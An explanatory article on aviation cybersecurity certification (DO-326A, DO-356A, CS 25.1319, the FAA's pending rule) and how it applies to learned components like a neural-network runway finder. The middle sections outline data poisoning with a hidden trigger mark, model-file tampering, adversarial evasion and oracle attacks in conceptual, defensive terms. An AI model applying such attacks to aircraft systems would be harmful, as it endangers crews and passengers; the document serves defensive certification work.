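# Airworthiness security standards and information security objectives for machine learning in aircraft

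## How aircraft are certified, and what an attacker could do to a learned component

Airworthiness security is the part of aircraft certification that deals with deliberate electronic attack. It aims only to keep an aircraft safe to fly even if someone interferes with its software, its data or the networks it connects to. It developed alongside the older field of system and software safety, whose engineers guard against mistakes and breakdowns but have not had to consider whether someone might cause them deliberately.

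Machine learning complicates both fields. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image, gets its behaviour from example data rather than a programmer's instructions. An attacker can corrupt the data, alter the numbers that training produced, or show the finished network a misleading image. European rules for such components are still being written. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a consultation document, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving toward requirements specific to each domain of aviation.

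### Who approves an aircraft, and against what

To put a new airliner into service, a manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which is an authority's approval of a design from which the company may then build many aircraft. EASA grants type certificates in the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants them in the United States. Engines and propellers need their own type certificates, and a company that modifies another company's certified aircraft, such as by adding a camera system, applies for a supplemental type certificate. The applicant must show that the design meets each requirement.

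For large aeroplanes, those requirements are in CS-25 in Europe and in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations in the United States. Where the two differ, an applicant who wants approval in both places generally has to meet both, as the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule on protecting aircraft from electronic attack, explains. If a design has an unusual feature that the regulations don't adequately cover, the FAA writes a special condition, which is a rule for that one design.

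The regulations are brief, and most of the detail is in non-binding guidance and industry standards. Regulators publish guidance that describes one way to meet a rule, which EASA calls acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and the FAA calls advisory circulars. An applicant may propose another way and argue for it. In this guidance, regulators recognise technical standards from three industry bodies: RTCA in the United States, its European counterpart EUROCAE, and the engineering society SAE International. Joint RTCA and EUROCAE committees write many of the standards, so one text often has both an RTCA DO number and a EUROCAE ED number. The software standard DO-178C is also ED-12C, and the security process standard DO-326A is also ED-202A. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) treats such pairs as equivalent, and the scope statement for ED-202A in the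 GlobalSpec standards catalogue defines the threat in the same words as the one for DO-326A.

RTCA, EUROCAE and SAE sell their standards. A reader who has not bought the 370-page security methods standard, DO-356A, can see little more than its scope statement. Public accounts therefore rely mostly on the open regulatory texts, supplemented by researchers' summaries of the standards.

### From severity to a development assurance level

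Engineers begin a safety assessment by asking, for each function of the aircraft, what would happen if it were lost or went wrong. They call each outcome a failure condition and place it in one of five classes. The FAA's advisory circular on this assessment, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), pairs each class with a limit on how often the condition may occur. Torens, in *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*, counted how many DO-178C objectives go with each class. The table combines these limits and counts, and its last column also gives the number of objectives that someone other than the developer must verify.

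| Severity class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹, and never from a single failure | A | 71 (30) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too burdened to be relied on; a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 (18) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; much heavier crew workload; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 (5) |
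| Minor | Slight loss of margin; slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D | 26 (2) |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 (0) |

A fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million flight hours. Over those hours, a given catastrophic condition would be expected to occur 0.06 times at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and six times at 10⁻⁷. The FAA treats these figures as an aid to engineering judgement, not a substitute for it.

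Such calculations work for parts that wear out, but not for a mistake in a program, which is present in every copy and takes effect whenever the right inputs occur. Testing cannot rule out such mistakes in a complex system, because nobody can test all its possible states. Regulators therefore accept development assurance as evidence, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The amount required depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. The safety assessment assigns a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E to each function, and then to each piece of software or hardware that serves it. A function that computes runway position starts at DAL A if a wrong position could destroy the aircraft, but D may be enough if the crew would simply look out of the window instead.

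For software, the level fixes how much of DO-178C applies. RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1981 and the current version in 2011. EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), explains that the standard consists of objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence the applicant should be able to produce. Developers write down what the software must do, refine those high-level requirements into low-level ones, and write code from them. They keep trace links in both directions, so that a reviewer can go from any requirement to its code and tests, and from any piece of code back to the reason it exists. They draw the tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code the tests never exercised. Unexercised code may point to a missing test or requirement, or to a function that nobody asked for. Configuration management identifies and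 controls every version of every document, source file and test, so that the program in the aircraft is the one that passed.

### Errors, failures and attacks

Suppose the runway finder puts the runway thirty metres to the left of where it is. Somebody may have mislabelled a batch of training images, which is a development error. The camera's sensor may have degraded in flight, which is a random failure whose rate engineers can estimate from experience with similar sensors. Or somebody may have replaced the network's file on purpose.

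The older safety rules cover the wrong labels and the worn sensor, but not the replaced file. The FAA defines an error as a wrong or omitted action by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in development, which includes the wrong labels. It defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, which includes the worn sensor. An error may cause a failure but does not count as one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) cautions that machine-learning researchers also use "error" for the distance between the function a model has learned and the one it should have learned. The FAA requires applicants to consider external events such as lightning, ice and bird strikes, but its definition of an external event expressly excludes sabotage, such as replacing the file. The scope statement of DO-356A, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security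 Methods and Considerations* (2018), likewise says that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption."

The omission matters because failure-rate calculations can assume that channels fail independently, and an attack can violate that assumption. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, and a designer may rely on that figure. But a person who can load a bad file into one channel can probably load it into the other, and can choose the time and weather. Because no failure rate describes this, security engineers weigh severity against how difficult an attack would be, a procedure with its own history and standards.

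All of these texts use the term intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI) for the threat. It covers deliberate human action that could affect the aircraft through unauthorised access to information or to system interfaces, or through their unauthorised use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction. This includes malware and forged data, but not electromagnetic jamming or physical attacks such as bombs and cut cables, which fall under other rules. The FAA narrows the duty further, to interactions that may harm the safety of the aircraft. It gives the example of devices that process passengers' credit cards, which fall outside the airworthiness rules unless they offer a way into systems that matter for safety. The scope is less clear for navigation signals. DO-326A, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), excludes services that national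 agencies run, including GPS, while the FAA lists GPS data among the sources from which a vulnerability may enter an aircraft.

### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Thousands or millions of these units, arranged in layers, turn the pixels of an image into an estimate of where the runway is. We write x for the image, θ for all the weights and biases, and h_θ(x) for the network's estimate. The code that performs the multiplications is short and much the same for every task, so what the network does depends on θ.

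Nobody chooses θ by hand. In supervised learning, the approach on which most aviation guidance concentrates, engineers collect n examples, each an image xᵢ with its correct answer uᵢ, and let a training algorithm search for the parameters that make

(1/n) · Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

as small as possible, where the loss L measures how far an answer lies from the correct one. The algorithm runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and goes on to the next. At no point does anyone write a rule such as "a runway has two long parallel edges." If the network uses one, it is because the examples rewarded it.

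This is hard to reconcile with DO-178C. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) applied the standard's objectives to a neural network and found that traceability fails, because no reviewer can say which requirement a given weight serves. Code coverage also loses its meaning. They cite a result in which one randomly picked input exercised all of a network's code, which does not show that the weights are right. They could still argue for certifying software at Level D, where the objectives on low-level requirements do not apply. In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper published ahead of any rule, EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning only where the learned part contains no DAL A or B items. To fill the gap, the agency proposes "learning assurance",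 a set of planned activities for checking the data, the training and the resulting model.

The same opacity helps an attacker, because a reviewer who might catch a malicious line of source code by reading it could not catch a malicious change to a few thousand weights that way.

### One model from data to flight

The company that builds the runway finder starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, including which runways, from what distance, and in what light and weather. It then gathers images that match those conditions from test flights, suppliers or simulators, and people or programs mark the runway's corners in each image. In *poisoning*, an attacker alters this training data, changing some of the xᵢ or uᵢ above, so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. With enough control over the data, an attacker might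 teach the network to shift its estimate of the runway's position sideways whenever a particular mark appears beside the runway, and to behave perfectly otherwise. The attacker needs no access to an aircraft and may alter the data years before the aircraft flies.

Engineers then train the model on ordinary computers on the ground. They keep back some of the images to test the result, and freeze the parameters when they are satisfied. Dmitriev et al. and Delseny et al. both consider only models that stop learning before they enter service. A model that kept adjusting its weights in flight would raise further problems. Many projects start with a network that someone else has trained for general image recognition and adapt it. iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI, classes manipulation of such pre-trained components as "model poisoning", a separate attack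 from data poisoning.

*Model tampering* means altering a trained model's parameters θ, its file or its memory at run time, without changing the training examples. The first opportunity comes when engineers translate the network into code for the airborne computer, often with less precise numbers, because that computer is usually smaller than the one used for training. Delseny and colleagues mention the effects of floating-point arithmetic and the predictability of response times among the concerns at this stage. The weights may end up inside the program or in a separate parameter file. DO-178C has rules for parameter files, but Dmitriev and colleagues advise against using one because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents can produce, which they consider impossible for a large network.

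Finished software often reaches the aircraft as field-loadable software, which maintenance staff install without removing the equipment. EASA asks that such software be protected against corruption and partial loading, that its part number be verifiable once it is in the equipment, and that nobody be able to start the loading function inadvertently in cruise. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but a person who deliberately substitutes a file can copy the part number too. Field-loadable software is first on the FAA's list of places where vulnerabilities arise, followed by maintenance laptops. The list also includes airline networks at the gate, USB devices, satellite links and pilots' tablets.

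In flight, the model only computes outputs and does not learn. Conventional software crops and scales the camera image, the network returns its estimate, and more conventional software checks that estimate and passes it on. EASA calls the model and the conventional software around it the AI/ML constituent. An attacker who has not tampered with the training data or the model file can still attempt *evasion*, which means crafting an input x so that a model with correct parameters θ gives a wrong output. EASA describes the typical case as a search for small perturbations of the input that produce large changes in the output. The altered image may arrive electronically, through a compromised link between camera and computer, which is clearly IUEI. A pattern painted on the ground near the threshold is harder to classify, because it reaches the model through the lens, as any legitimate scene does,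 and the attacker has not gained access to anything.

Knowing the model makes it easier to find a perturbation that works, and an attacker can gain that knowledge through an *oracle attack*. The attacker feeds the model chosen inputs x, records the outputs h_θ(x), and from many such pairs learns enough to copy the model or prepare another attack on it. The attacker could do this on the ground, using a second-hand unit wired up on a bench. EASA warns applicants not to treat oracle attacks merely as a loss of intellectual property, because attackers can use what they learn to design evasion or poisoning attacks that do more harm.

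## How a separate security process was created and became a certification rule

Section 25.1309 of the American regulations, like its European counterpart CS 25.1309, requires applicants to analyse what would happen if an aircraft's systems failed. The FAA's circular on system design and analysis, rather than the rule itself, excludes sabotage in its definition of an external event. An applicant who follows the circular therefore leaves deliberate acts off the list of possible causes. The FAA issued this edition of the circular in 2024, the year it also proposed a separate rule on electronic attack, so it evidently intends to handle sabotage outside the safety analysis.

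The exclusion mattered little for a long time because, as Torens points out, aircraft had few interfaces to outside systems, and designers could often control access to those interfaces. The Boeing 787's design, however, let passengers' networks connect to data networks that earlier airliners had kept isolated. The FAA found its existing regulations, including 25.1309, inadequate for the vulnerabilities that such connections create, and began to write special conditions.

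### Special conditions for connected aircraft

The FAA dates this practice to 2009. Since the 787, it has issued security special conditions for every new transport aeroplane and every relevant design change, including 68 between 2013 and 2022. They generally require the applicant to isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, whether from inside or outside the aircraft. The design must also prevent inadvertent or malicious changes to the equipment and networks needed for safe flight, and all other adverse impacts on them. The applicant must establish procedures that keep the protections working after delivery.

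An engineer cannot tell from such a text how much protection is enough. In the early projects, the FAA set out its technical positions in issue papers, documents used to track how the agency and an applicant resolve a certification question. The applicant wrote a plan that met those positions, and the FAA approved it. When RTCA published DO-326 and its companion documents, manufacturers asked to use them instead. Manufacturers therefore first used the security process to satisfy special conditions, years before any general rule required it.

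GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the current procedure. The applicant gives the FAA a risk assessment for the special condition, and FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture and decide how the applicant must address the risks. The applicant then assembles a prototype with every system in place and tests the protections under a plan that the FAA has approved. GAO notes that nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics. The people who write and apply these requirements therefore cannot check them against a record of accidents, as safety engineers can.

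### Why the committees wrote new documents

RTCA's Special Committee 216 and EUROCAE's Working Group 72 wrote the security standards together. DO-326 appeared in 2010 and its revision, DO-326A, in 2014. In *Cyber-Security and Safety for Aircraft and Aircraft Systems*, Fabre (2014) announced the revision to a mailing list of safety engineers and predicted that the FAA and EASA would recognise it.

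The committees could instead have pressed for a security chapter in DO-178C or in ARP4754A, the SAE guideline for developing whole aircraft and their systems. DO-178C has no security guidance and is a poor place for it because it covers only software. An attack may pass through several systems, and the best defence may be a locked equipment bay or a rule about who may carry a maintenance laptop. Torens concludes that security has to be addressed at the highest level of aircraft development, and finds DO-326A closer in scope to ARP4754A than to DO-178C.

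That reasoning does not rule out amending ARP4754A, but security engineers needed two things that would each have been a large addition to a development guideline: a way to grade threats that have no failure rate, and instructions for keeping defences up to date as attackers learn. A separate document was also more practical while special conditions were the only requirement, because the FAA could accept it for connected aircraft without reopening the guidance that every other project used.

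Some engineers would rather have one process for safety and security. Torens cites Piggin, who compared security standards for industrial control systems and called for standards that couple safety and security. Torens also cites Schoitsch and colleagues, who argued the same for automated road vehicles. The second edition of IEC 61508, a general standard on the safety of electronic systems, was a first attempt at this and brought security requirements into the safety process.

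Separating security from safety adds paperwork. Torens counts 54 objectives in DO-326A and 39 in DO-356A, compared with 71 in DO-178C. DO-356, the companion document on methods, more than quadrupled in length between 2014 and its 2018 revision. But these counts overstate the extra work, because some of the security objectives require development work that a software team already does. DO-356A explains how a team can extend its existing process to meet them, and an appendix marks which objectives are specific to security. The case for separate documents is stronger than the case for separate analyses, because security engineers need their own methods but protect the same functions that safety engineers have already studied.

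### The process step by step

DO-326A follows the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for aircraft development. They work down the left side of the V, turning aircraft functions into requirements for systems and then for individual hardware and software items. They then work up the right side, verifying the items, the systems and finally the aircraft. The standard adds four security risk assessments, with a preliminary one on the left and a final one on the right at both aircraft and system level. The table pairs each step with the related work under ARP4754A.

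| Step | Main inputs | Output | Related work under ARP4754A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for security aspects of certification | Intended functions; applicable rules | A plan agreed with the authority | Certification plan |
| Security scope, for the aircraft and then each system | Functions, interfaces, expected users and surroundings | List of assets; security perimeter; assumptions about what lies outside | Definition of functions and their allocation to systems |
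| Preliminary risk assessments | Scope; severities from the safety assessment | Threat conditions, threat scenarios and security requirements | Hazard assessment and preliminary safety assessments |
| Architecture and measures | Security requirements; draft design | Chosen measures, each allocated to a system or item | System architecture and allocation of requirements |
| Verification | Finished measures and their requirements | Test results and a list of remaining weaknesses | Verification of items, systems and aircraft |
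| Final risk assessments | Design as built; test results | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Final safety assessments |
| Guidance to integrators and operators | Assumptions, and measures that depend on people | Instructions for installation, operation and maintenance | Installation requirements and maintenance instructions |

A company that wants to add the camera-based runway finder to an airliner uses its plan for security aspects of certification to tell the authority which standards it will follow and what evidence it will produce. Early agreement matters because the company did not design the rest of the aircraft and may want to rely on protections that somebody else built.

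The engineers then define the scope. They list the assets, meaning the functions, data and equipment whose compromise could affect safety, and draw a security perimeter around what they will protect. Every connection that crosses the perimeter, such as the port for loading new software or the link from the camera, is a possible way in. They also write down their assumptions about what lies outside, for example that the airline controls who may use its maintenance laptops. If they draw the perimeter at the aircraft's loading port, the computers used to train the neural network fall outside it, and the security of those computers becomes another assumption.

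In the preliminary risk assessment of the aircraft, the security engineers identify which failure conditions on the safety team's list an attacker could cause. For example, the list will already include a wrong runway position shown without warning on final approach. The security engineers may add conditions that the safety team dismissed because they would need several independent faults at once, since an attacker can arrange such a combination. An attack's effect on the aircraft or its occupants is called a threat condition, and the engineers rate its severity on the same scale as a failure condition. They then work out threat scenarios. Each scenario describes one path to a threat condition, including the source of the attack, the entry point, the weakness and the target. The engineers judge how feasible each scenario is, which is called its level of threat. If the combination of severity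 and feasibility is unacceptable, they write a security requirement.

They repeat the exercise for each system, now with enough design detail to name particular connectors and protocols, and then choose security measures. A digital signature on the model file would let the airborne computer reject a substituted file, and comparison with a second source of position would limit the effect of a successful attack. Each measure becomes a requirement in the ordinary system design, where the safety engineers have to examine it. For example, a signature check that wrongly rejected a valid file could leave the crew without the function, which is itself a failure condition.

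Verification includes testing that each security measure meets its requirement and trying to bypass it. The FAA wanted applicants to do all security testing for certification on conformed equipment, meaning equipment that inspectors have confirmed matches the design. EASA replied in its *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020) that conformed equipment is not always available for security tests, and left the matter to the industry standards. An applicant may therefore have to attack a laboratory rig and then argue that the result also holds for the aircraft.

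The final assessments revisit the threat scenarios using the finished design and the test results, first for the systems and then for the aircraft. The applicant must show that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the assessment is complete and correct. Completeness is harder to show because tests can confirm that a signature check works, but not that the engineers have thought of every way an attacker could get in.

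Some security measures depend on people the applicant does not employ. The supplier of a system therefore tells the installer which protections the installation must provide, and the holder of the aircraft's design approval tells airlines what they must do. The applicant also sends the authority a final summary that corresponds to the original plan.

How much of this the authority sees depends on how severe the effects of an attack could be. According to Torens's summary, DO-326A lists eight plans. Where an attack could have catastrophic or hazardous effects, the standard recommends five of them, two with independence, and leaves the other three open to negotiation. For minor effects, all eight are negotiable.

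### From a working group to CS 25.1319

By 2014 the FAA had decided that a growing number of special conditions was a poor substitute for a rule. Requirements written project by project could become inconsistent with each other and with those of other countries. In December of that year, an FAA advisory committee took on the task of recommending rules and guidance. It set up a working group of government and industry experts from several countries. The group included EASA, which was also relying on special conditions.

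In August 2016 the group delivered unanimous recommendations, including the text of a rule that requires an applicant to protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks, "considered separately and in relation to other systems", from IUEI that may harm safety. The applicant must do this by showing that it has identified and assessed the security risks and mitigated them as necessary. If protections are needed, the applicant must also provide the procedures and instructions that keep them working. The phrase about other systems reflects the group's concern that an attack can spread from one system to the next.

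EASA was the first to act on this, publishing a proposed amendment, NPA 2019-01, in February 2019. It did not set up its own drafting group because it considered that the earlier group had the right experts. EASA received 287 comments from 32 organisations and individuals, which it called generally supportive.

The sharpest objections came from other regulators. The FAA argued that the proposal would impose transport-aeroplane requirements on helicopters at prohibitive cost, and that the working group had called for tailored guidance. The FAA wanted to continue with issue papers under the existing helicopter rules until the industry had more experience. EASA marked the comment "noted", meaning that it acknowledged the comment without changing the text. Switzerland's aviation office rejected the claim that the proposal would have no adverse economic effects. It said that a company modifying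 someone else's aircraft would have to train staff, carry out an extra risk assessment and perhaps obtain data that the original manufacturer might not supply. It asked EASA to phase the rules in, starting with new designs. EASA accepted the point, but promised only to reflect it better in the explanatory note.

Rolls-Royce asked what unit of risk the new rule would use, and whether an applicant should convert an attack into events per flight hour and compare the result with 10⁻⁹. An attack has no failure rate to convert. EASA instead referred the company to a table in ED-203A.

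John Connolly of the engineering consultancy Atkins proposed a smaller change to bring safety and security together: amending the 1309 rules so that a system's "improper functioning" included the effects of unauthorised electronic interactions. EASA left 1309 as it was, but said a later amendment might add a cross-reference. Connolly also complained that the draft covered only deliberate interactions, and EASA pointed to the definition of IUEI in reply. The UK Civil Aviation Authority asked for standard compliance forms and for competence standards for the people who check the work. EASA considered ED-202A, ED-203A and ED-204 detailed enough without the forms, and left competence to its separate rules on how organisations manage information security, now known as Part-IS.

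EASA adopted the amendments on 1 July 2020 through ED Decision 2020/006/R. For large aeroplanes, the decision added CS 25.1319, which uses the working group's text. It made similar changes for small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, but EASA left drones for a later proposal. An applicant must comply with CS 25.1319 once it is part of the certification basis, the list of requirements that a particular design must meet.

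AMC 20-42, issued with the same decision, describes one way to comply. The applicant carries out a product information security risk assessment (PISRA) to identify the attacks that could affect safety and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. AMC 20-42 refers applicants to the EUROCAE standards for the method, but these remain optional because the AMC is only one way to comply.

### The American rule is still a proposal

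The United States started the work that led to CS 25.1319 but has not yet finished its own version. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to consider revising its certification regulations and take account of the working group's recommendations. The FAA published its proposal on 21 August 2024. Three months earlier, a new law had given its Administrator sole authority to make cybersecurity rules for aircraft, engines and propellers, according to Jones Day's *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024).

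The proposal would add section 25.1319 for transport aeroplanes and matching paragraphs for engine and propeller controls. The FAA rearranged the working group's text to fit its own format but intends the same substance as EASA's rule. It also expects applicants to keep using their current methods for satisfying special conditions. As written, however, the special conditions require applicants to prevent all adverse impacts, whereas the proposed rule requires mitigation "as necessary" and so allows some risk to remain.

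Unlike EASA, the FAA proposes no new rule for small aeroplanes or helicopters, because it considers existing rules, including the helicopter versions of 1309, sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that 25.1309 is inadequate for airliners. The likely reason, given in the FAA's 2019 comments to EASA, is its policy of matching the amount of regulation to the risk that each class of aircraft presents. Smaller aircraft also have a separate industry standard, ASTM's F3532. According to the scope statement in iTeh's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*, it covers threat identification, security measures, risk assessment and documentation, and applicants must ask their authority whether it will accept the practice.

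The expected savings are small. The FAA estimates that each special condition takes about 170 hours of staff time and costs the agency $13,498. If it would otherwise issue another 68 over the next decade, the rule would save it about $918,000 before discounting, or about $92,000 a year. The FAA had no estimate of manufacturers' savings and asked them for data. The stronger argument for the rule is that manufacturers seeking approval in both the US and Europe could work to a single set of requirements from the start of a project.

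The comment period closed in October 2024. On 1 June 2026 the FAA published another set of special conditions, for Boeing 757-200s with a Honeywell modification that may open them to external networks. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. In July GAO still described the rule as proposed, and the FAA does not appear to have issued it since. As of late 2026, an applicant for certification of a large aeroplane must therefore meet a general security rule in Europe and a special condition for its own design in the United States.

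Matching texts may not remove every difference between the FAA and EASA. In joint committee meeting minutes published by RTCA (2025), one member warned that the agencies define an unsafe condition differently. The FAA reserves the term for catastrophic and hazardous effects, while EASA also includes major effects that occur frequently. The same attack on the same aircraft could therefore require more protection in Europe.

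### Aircraft in service

An aircraft may fly for decades after the final risk assessment, and new weaknesses will emerge in that time. DO-355A, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-204A, applies from the point where DO-326A stops. According to GlobalSpec's entry, it covers operation, support, maintenance, administration and decommissioning. An organisation that subcontracts any of this work remains responsible for the aircraft's security.

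In the United States, an airline needs an aircraft network security program for any aircraft whose special conditions rely on action by the operator. The company that holds the design approval supplies guidance, which the airline turns into procedures for controlling access to networks and software and for recognising and recovering from incidents. The FAA checks these programs as part of its ordinary airline oversight. Its 2024 proposal would also extend the manufacturer's instructions to the data that aircraft exchange with ground systems, such as engine-health records, and to software reprogramming, which would include replacing the runway finder's model file with a newer version.

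Regulators sometimes find a weakness in aircraft already flying that is serious enough to order a repair through an airworthiness directive. In January 2025 Canada's aviation authority issued one for certain Bombardier aeroplanes to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA followed in February 2026 with a rule requiring owners to fit locking features to network interfaces to prevent unauthorised access, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). Applying DO-178C more carefully would not have provided this physical fix.

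### The B revision

EUROCAE has replaced ED-202A with ED-202B. Goebel (2024), in *New Publication*, a post on EASA's cybersecurity forum, gives the date as 17 October 2024, while EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* gives 30 September. The American equivalent is DO-326B, which the industry now treats as current. In July 2026, EUROCAE and RTCA issued identical reports answering common questions about applying ED-202B and DO-326B together with the methods document, as Papageorgiou (2026) announced in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*.

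The revision leaves the process largely as it was and concentrates on changes to existing aircraft. RTCA's partner EUROCAE lists the main differences as better explanations of the security process and of change impact analysis, and a new questionnaire for carrying out that analysis. When EUROCAE (2024) put the draft out for comment, it explained that applicants needed to know the minimum work required when a modification brings a security threat to a product first certified without security requirements. Switzerland had raised much the same problem in 2019. The problem would also arise if the runway finder's maker wanted to install it on an airliner older than the 787.

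The methods document has moved more slowly. When the joint committee met in spring 2025, it was preparing a limited "Change 1" to DO-356A and had put off larger matters, such as objectives for security logging, to a full revision. EASA's representatives said they planned no new regulations in the coming months but expected to update AMC 20-42 for helicopters. The FAA was still working on the advisory circular for its proposed rule. One member said that under US law the FAA can directly use only consensus standards, and that a committee report does not qualify. On that reading, the July 2026 question-and-answer report can help an applicant interpret DO-326B and DO-356A, but the FAA could not accept it by itself as a means of compliance.

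## Where security work meets DO-178C

Under DO-326A, an applicant has to judge how feasible an attack is and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The method for doing so is in DO-356A, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-203A. DO-356A also affects software teams more directly than DO-326A does. Blecken, Hintze and God found in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024) that 32 of its 39 assurance objectives apply to individual pieces of software or hardware as well as to larger systems. A software team has to fit these objectives into a DO-178C process that was not designed for them.

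### From threat scenario to acceptable risk

According to Blecken and colleagues, a threat scenario records the source, entry point, weakness, target, attack path and any security measures already in place. In one scenario for the runway finder, a maintenance contractor (the source) connects a laptop to the aircraft's software loading port (the entry point). The airborne computer checks a file's part number and checksum but not who produced it (the weakness), so it accepts an altered model file (the target). The crew later see a wrong runway position on final approach. If the attacker broke into the supplier's computers instead, the threat condition would be the same, but the engineers would write a separate scenario because they would have to block that path at a different point.

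The engineers judge the level of threat by estimating how hard the attack would be. *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* (Lomas, 2025) describes a scoring method with three factors. Preparation depends on whether the attacker can work from public information or needs inside knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on whether the attack is possible at any time or only in certain phases of flight. Execution depends on the attacker's expertise and on whether ordinary tools are enough. The engineers score each vulnerability and security control on the attack path to get an effective protection level between 0 (none) and 30 (very high). They also have to score every route on which an attacker takes over one computer to reach another.

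The window of opportunity offers little protection against the contractor, because aircraft spend hours parked with maintenance staff on board. Preparation is harder, since the contractor must know the file format and alter the weights in a way that the checks after loading will not detect.

Two competent teams may rate the same attack differently. According to RTCA's minutes, a member at the spring 2025 committee meeting referred to four example methods in the document. LDRA's *The Aerospace Security Framework*, a paper from a vendor of software testing tools, describes DREAD, one of the methods used in general computing. DREAD adds scores for reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability to get a probability, adds damage and affected users to get an impact, and multiplies the two. A flaw that is hard to discover therefore gets a lower risk score, which is questionable for an aircraft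 that will fly for decades.

The worse the effect, the harder the attack has to be for the remaining risk to be acceptable. If the risk is too high, the applicant adds a security measure, evaluates how well it works, and repeats the assessment until every remaining risk is acceptable. The threshold depends on the kind of aircraft. According to EASA's AMC 20-42, for example, a threat condition with a major effect may be acceptable on a large helicopter but, depending on the level of threat, unacceptable on a large aeroplane. Lomas says applicants have to apply ED-203A only to systems whose compromise could have a major effect or worse.

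These ratings can go out of date. RTCA's (2026) minutes of the committee's December 2025 meeting record a debate about a risk assessment method that airlines will use, part of a forthcoming update to the ARINC 811 guidance. The method rates the likelihood of a threat by attackers' capability and ignores how technology may develop, mainly because airlines have to repeat the assessment every six months. AMC 20-42 sets no such interval for manufacturers, although it calls for them to assess new threats that they did not foresee in earlier assessments. As AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find, an attack that once required a team of experts may become possible for one moderately skilled person. A risk that was acceptable at certification can therefore become unacceptable without any change to the aircraft.

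### Security assurance levels

An applicant who relies on a signature check to make a risk acceptable needs evidence that the check works and that an attacker cannot easily bypass it. DO-356A grades the amount of evidence by security assurance level (SAL), from 0 to 3, with more objectives at higher levels. The table lists the SALs that Torens reports beside the DO-178C level for a failure of the same severity.

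| Worst effect | Security measures against an attack | Software level for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One at SAL 3 and one at SAL 2, independent, diverse and isolated from each other | A |
| Hazardous | SAL 3 | B |
| Major | SAL 2 | C |
| Minor | SAL 1 | D |
| None | SAL 0 | E |

The second measure against catastrophic effects provides defence in depth, so an attacker who gets past one barrier still faces another. Committee members disagree about how far to extend this to less severe effects. In spring 2025 they discussed backing up the SAL 3 measure for hazardous effects and the SAL 2 measure for major effects, each with a second measure at SAL 1. Matthieu Willm of Dassault Aviation warned that the pairing for hazardous effects could cause problems for older systems, whose designers never planned for two barriers. Another member feared that detailed rules on architecture would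 discourage better designs. Willm thought the allocation of SALs was too controversial for the limited update then in preparation and wanted to leave it to the full revision, DO-356B.

A DAL depends on what happens if a function fails, while a security assurance level (SAL) depends on what an attacker could do if a protection were missing or defeated. Lomas warns against confusing the two, which look so similar that people may treat them as interchangeable. An Italian military directive, Ministero della Difesa's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), includes an example of equivalence between SALs, DALs and the levels of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products.

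A gateway might send engine-health data from the avionics to the cabin's satellite link and block all traffic in the other direction. If it stops working, the airline loses some maintenance data, so the safety team might assign it DAL D. Letting traffic in by mistake would harm the aircraft only if someone had sent something harmful, and the safety assessment does not cover attacks. But if the gateway is the main barrier between passengers' devices and the flight controls, an attacker who defeated it could destroy the aircraft, so it needs SAL 3. The software team then has to do more than its DAL requires. For example, DO-356A has an objective that source code should conform to a security coding standard, whereas DO-178C does not require a Level D team to verify its source code against any standard. Conversely, flight-control software at DAL A may contain no security measure and rely entirely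 on the gateway.

The committee is still working out how to explain this relationship. As of December 2025, it had just added a section on SAL and DAL to its question-and-answer report, using recent FAA guidance.

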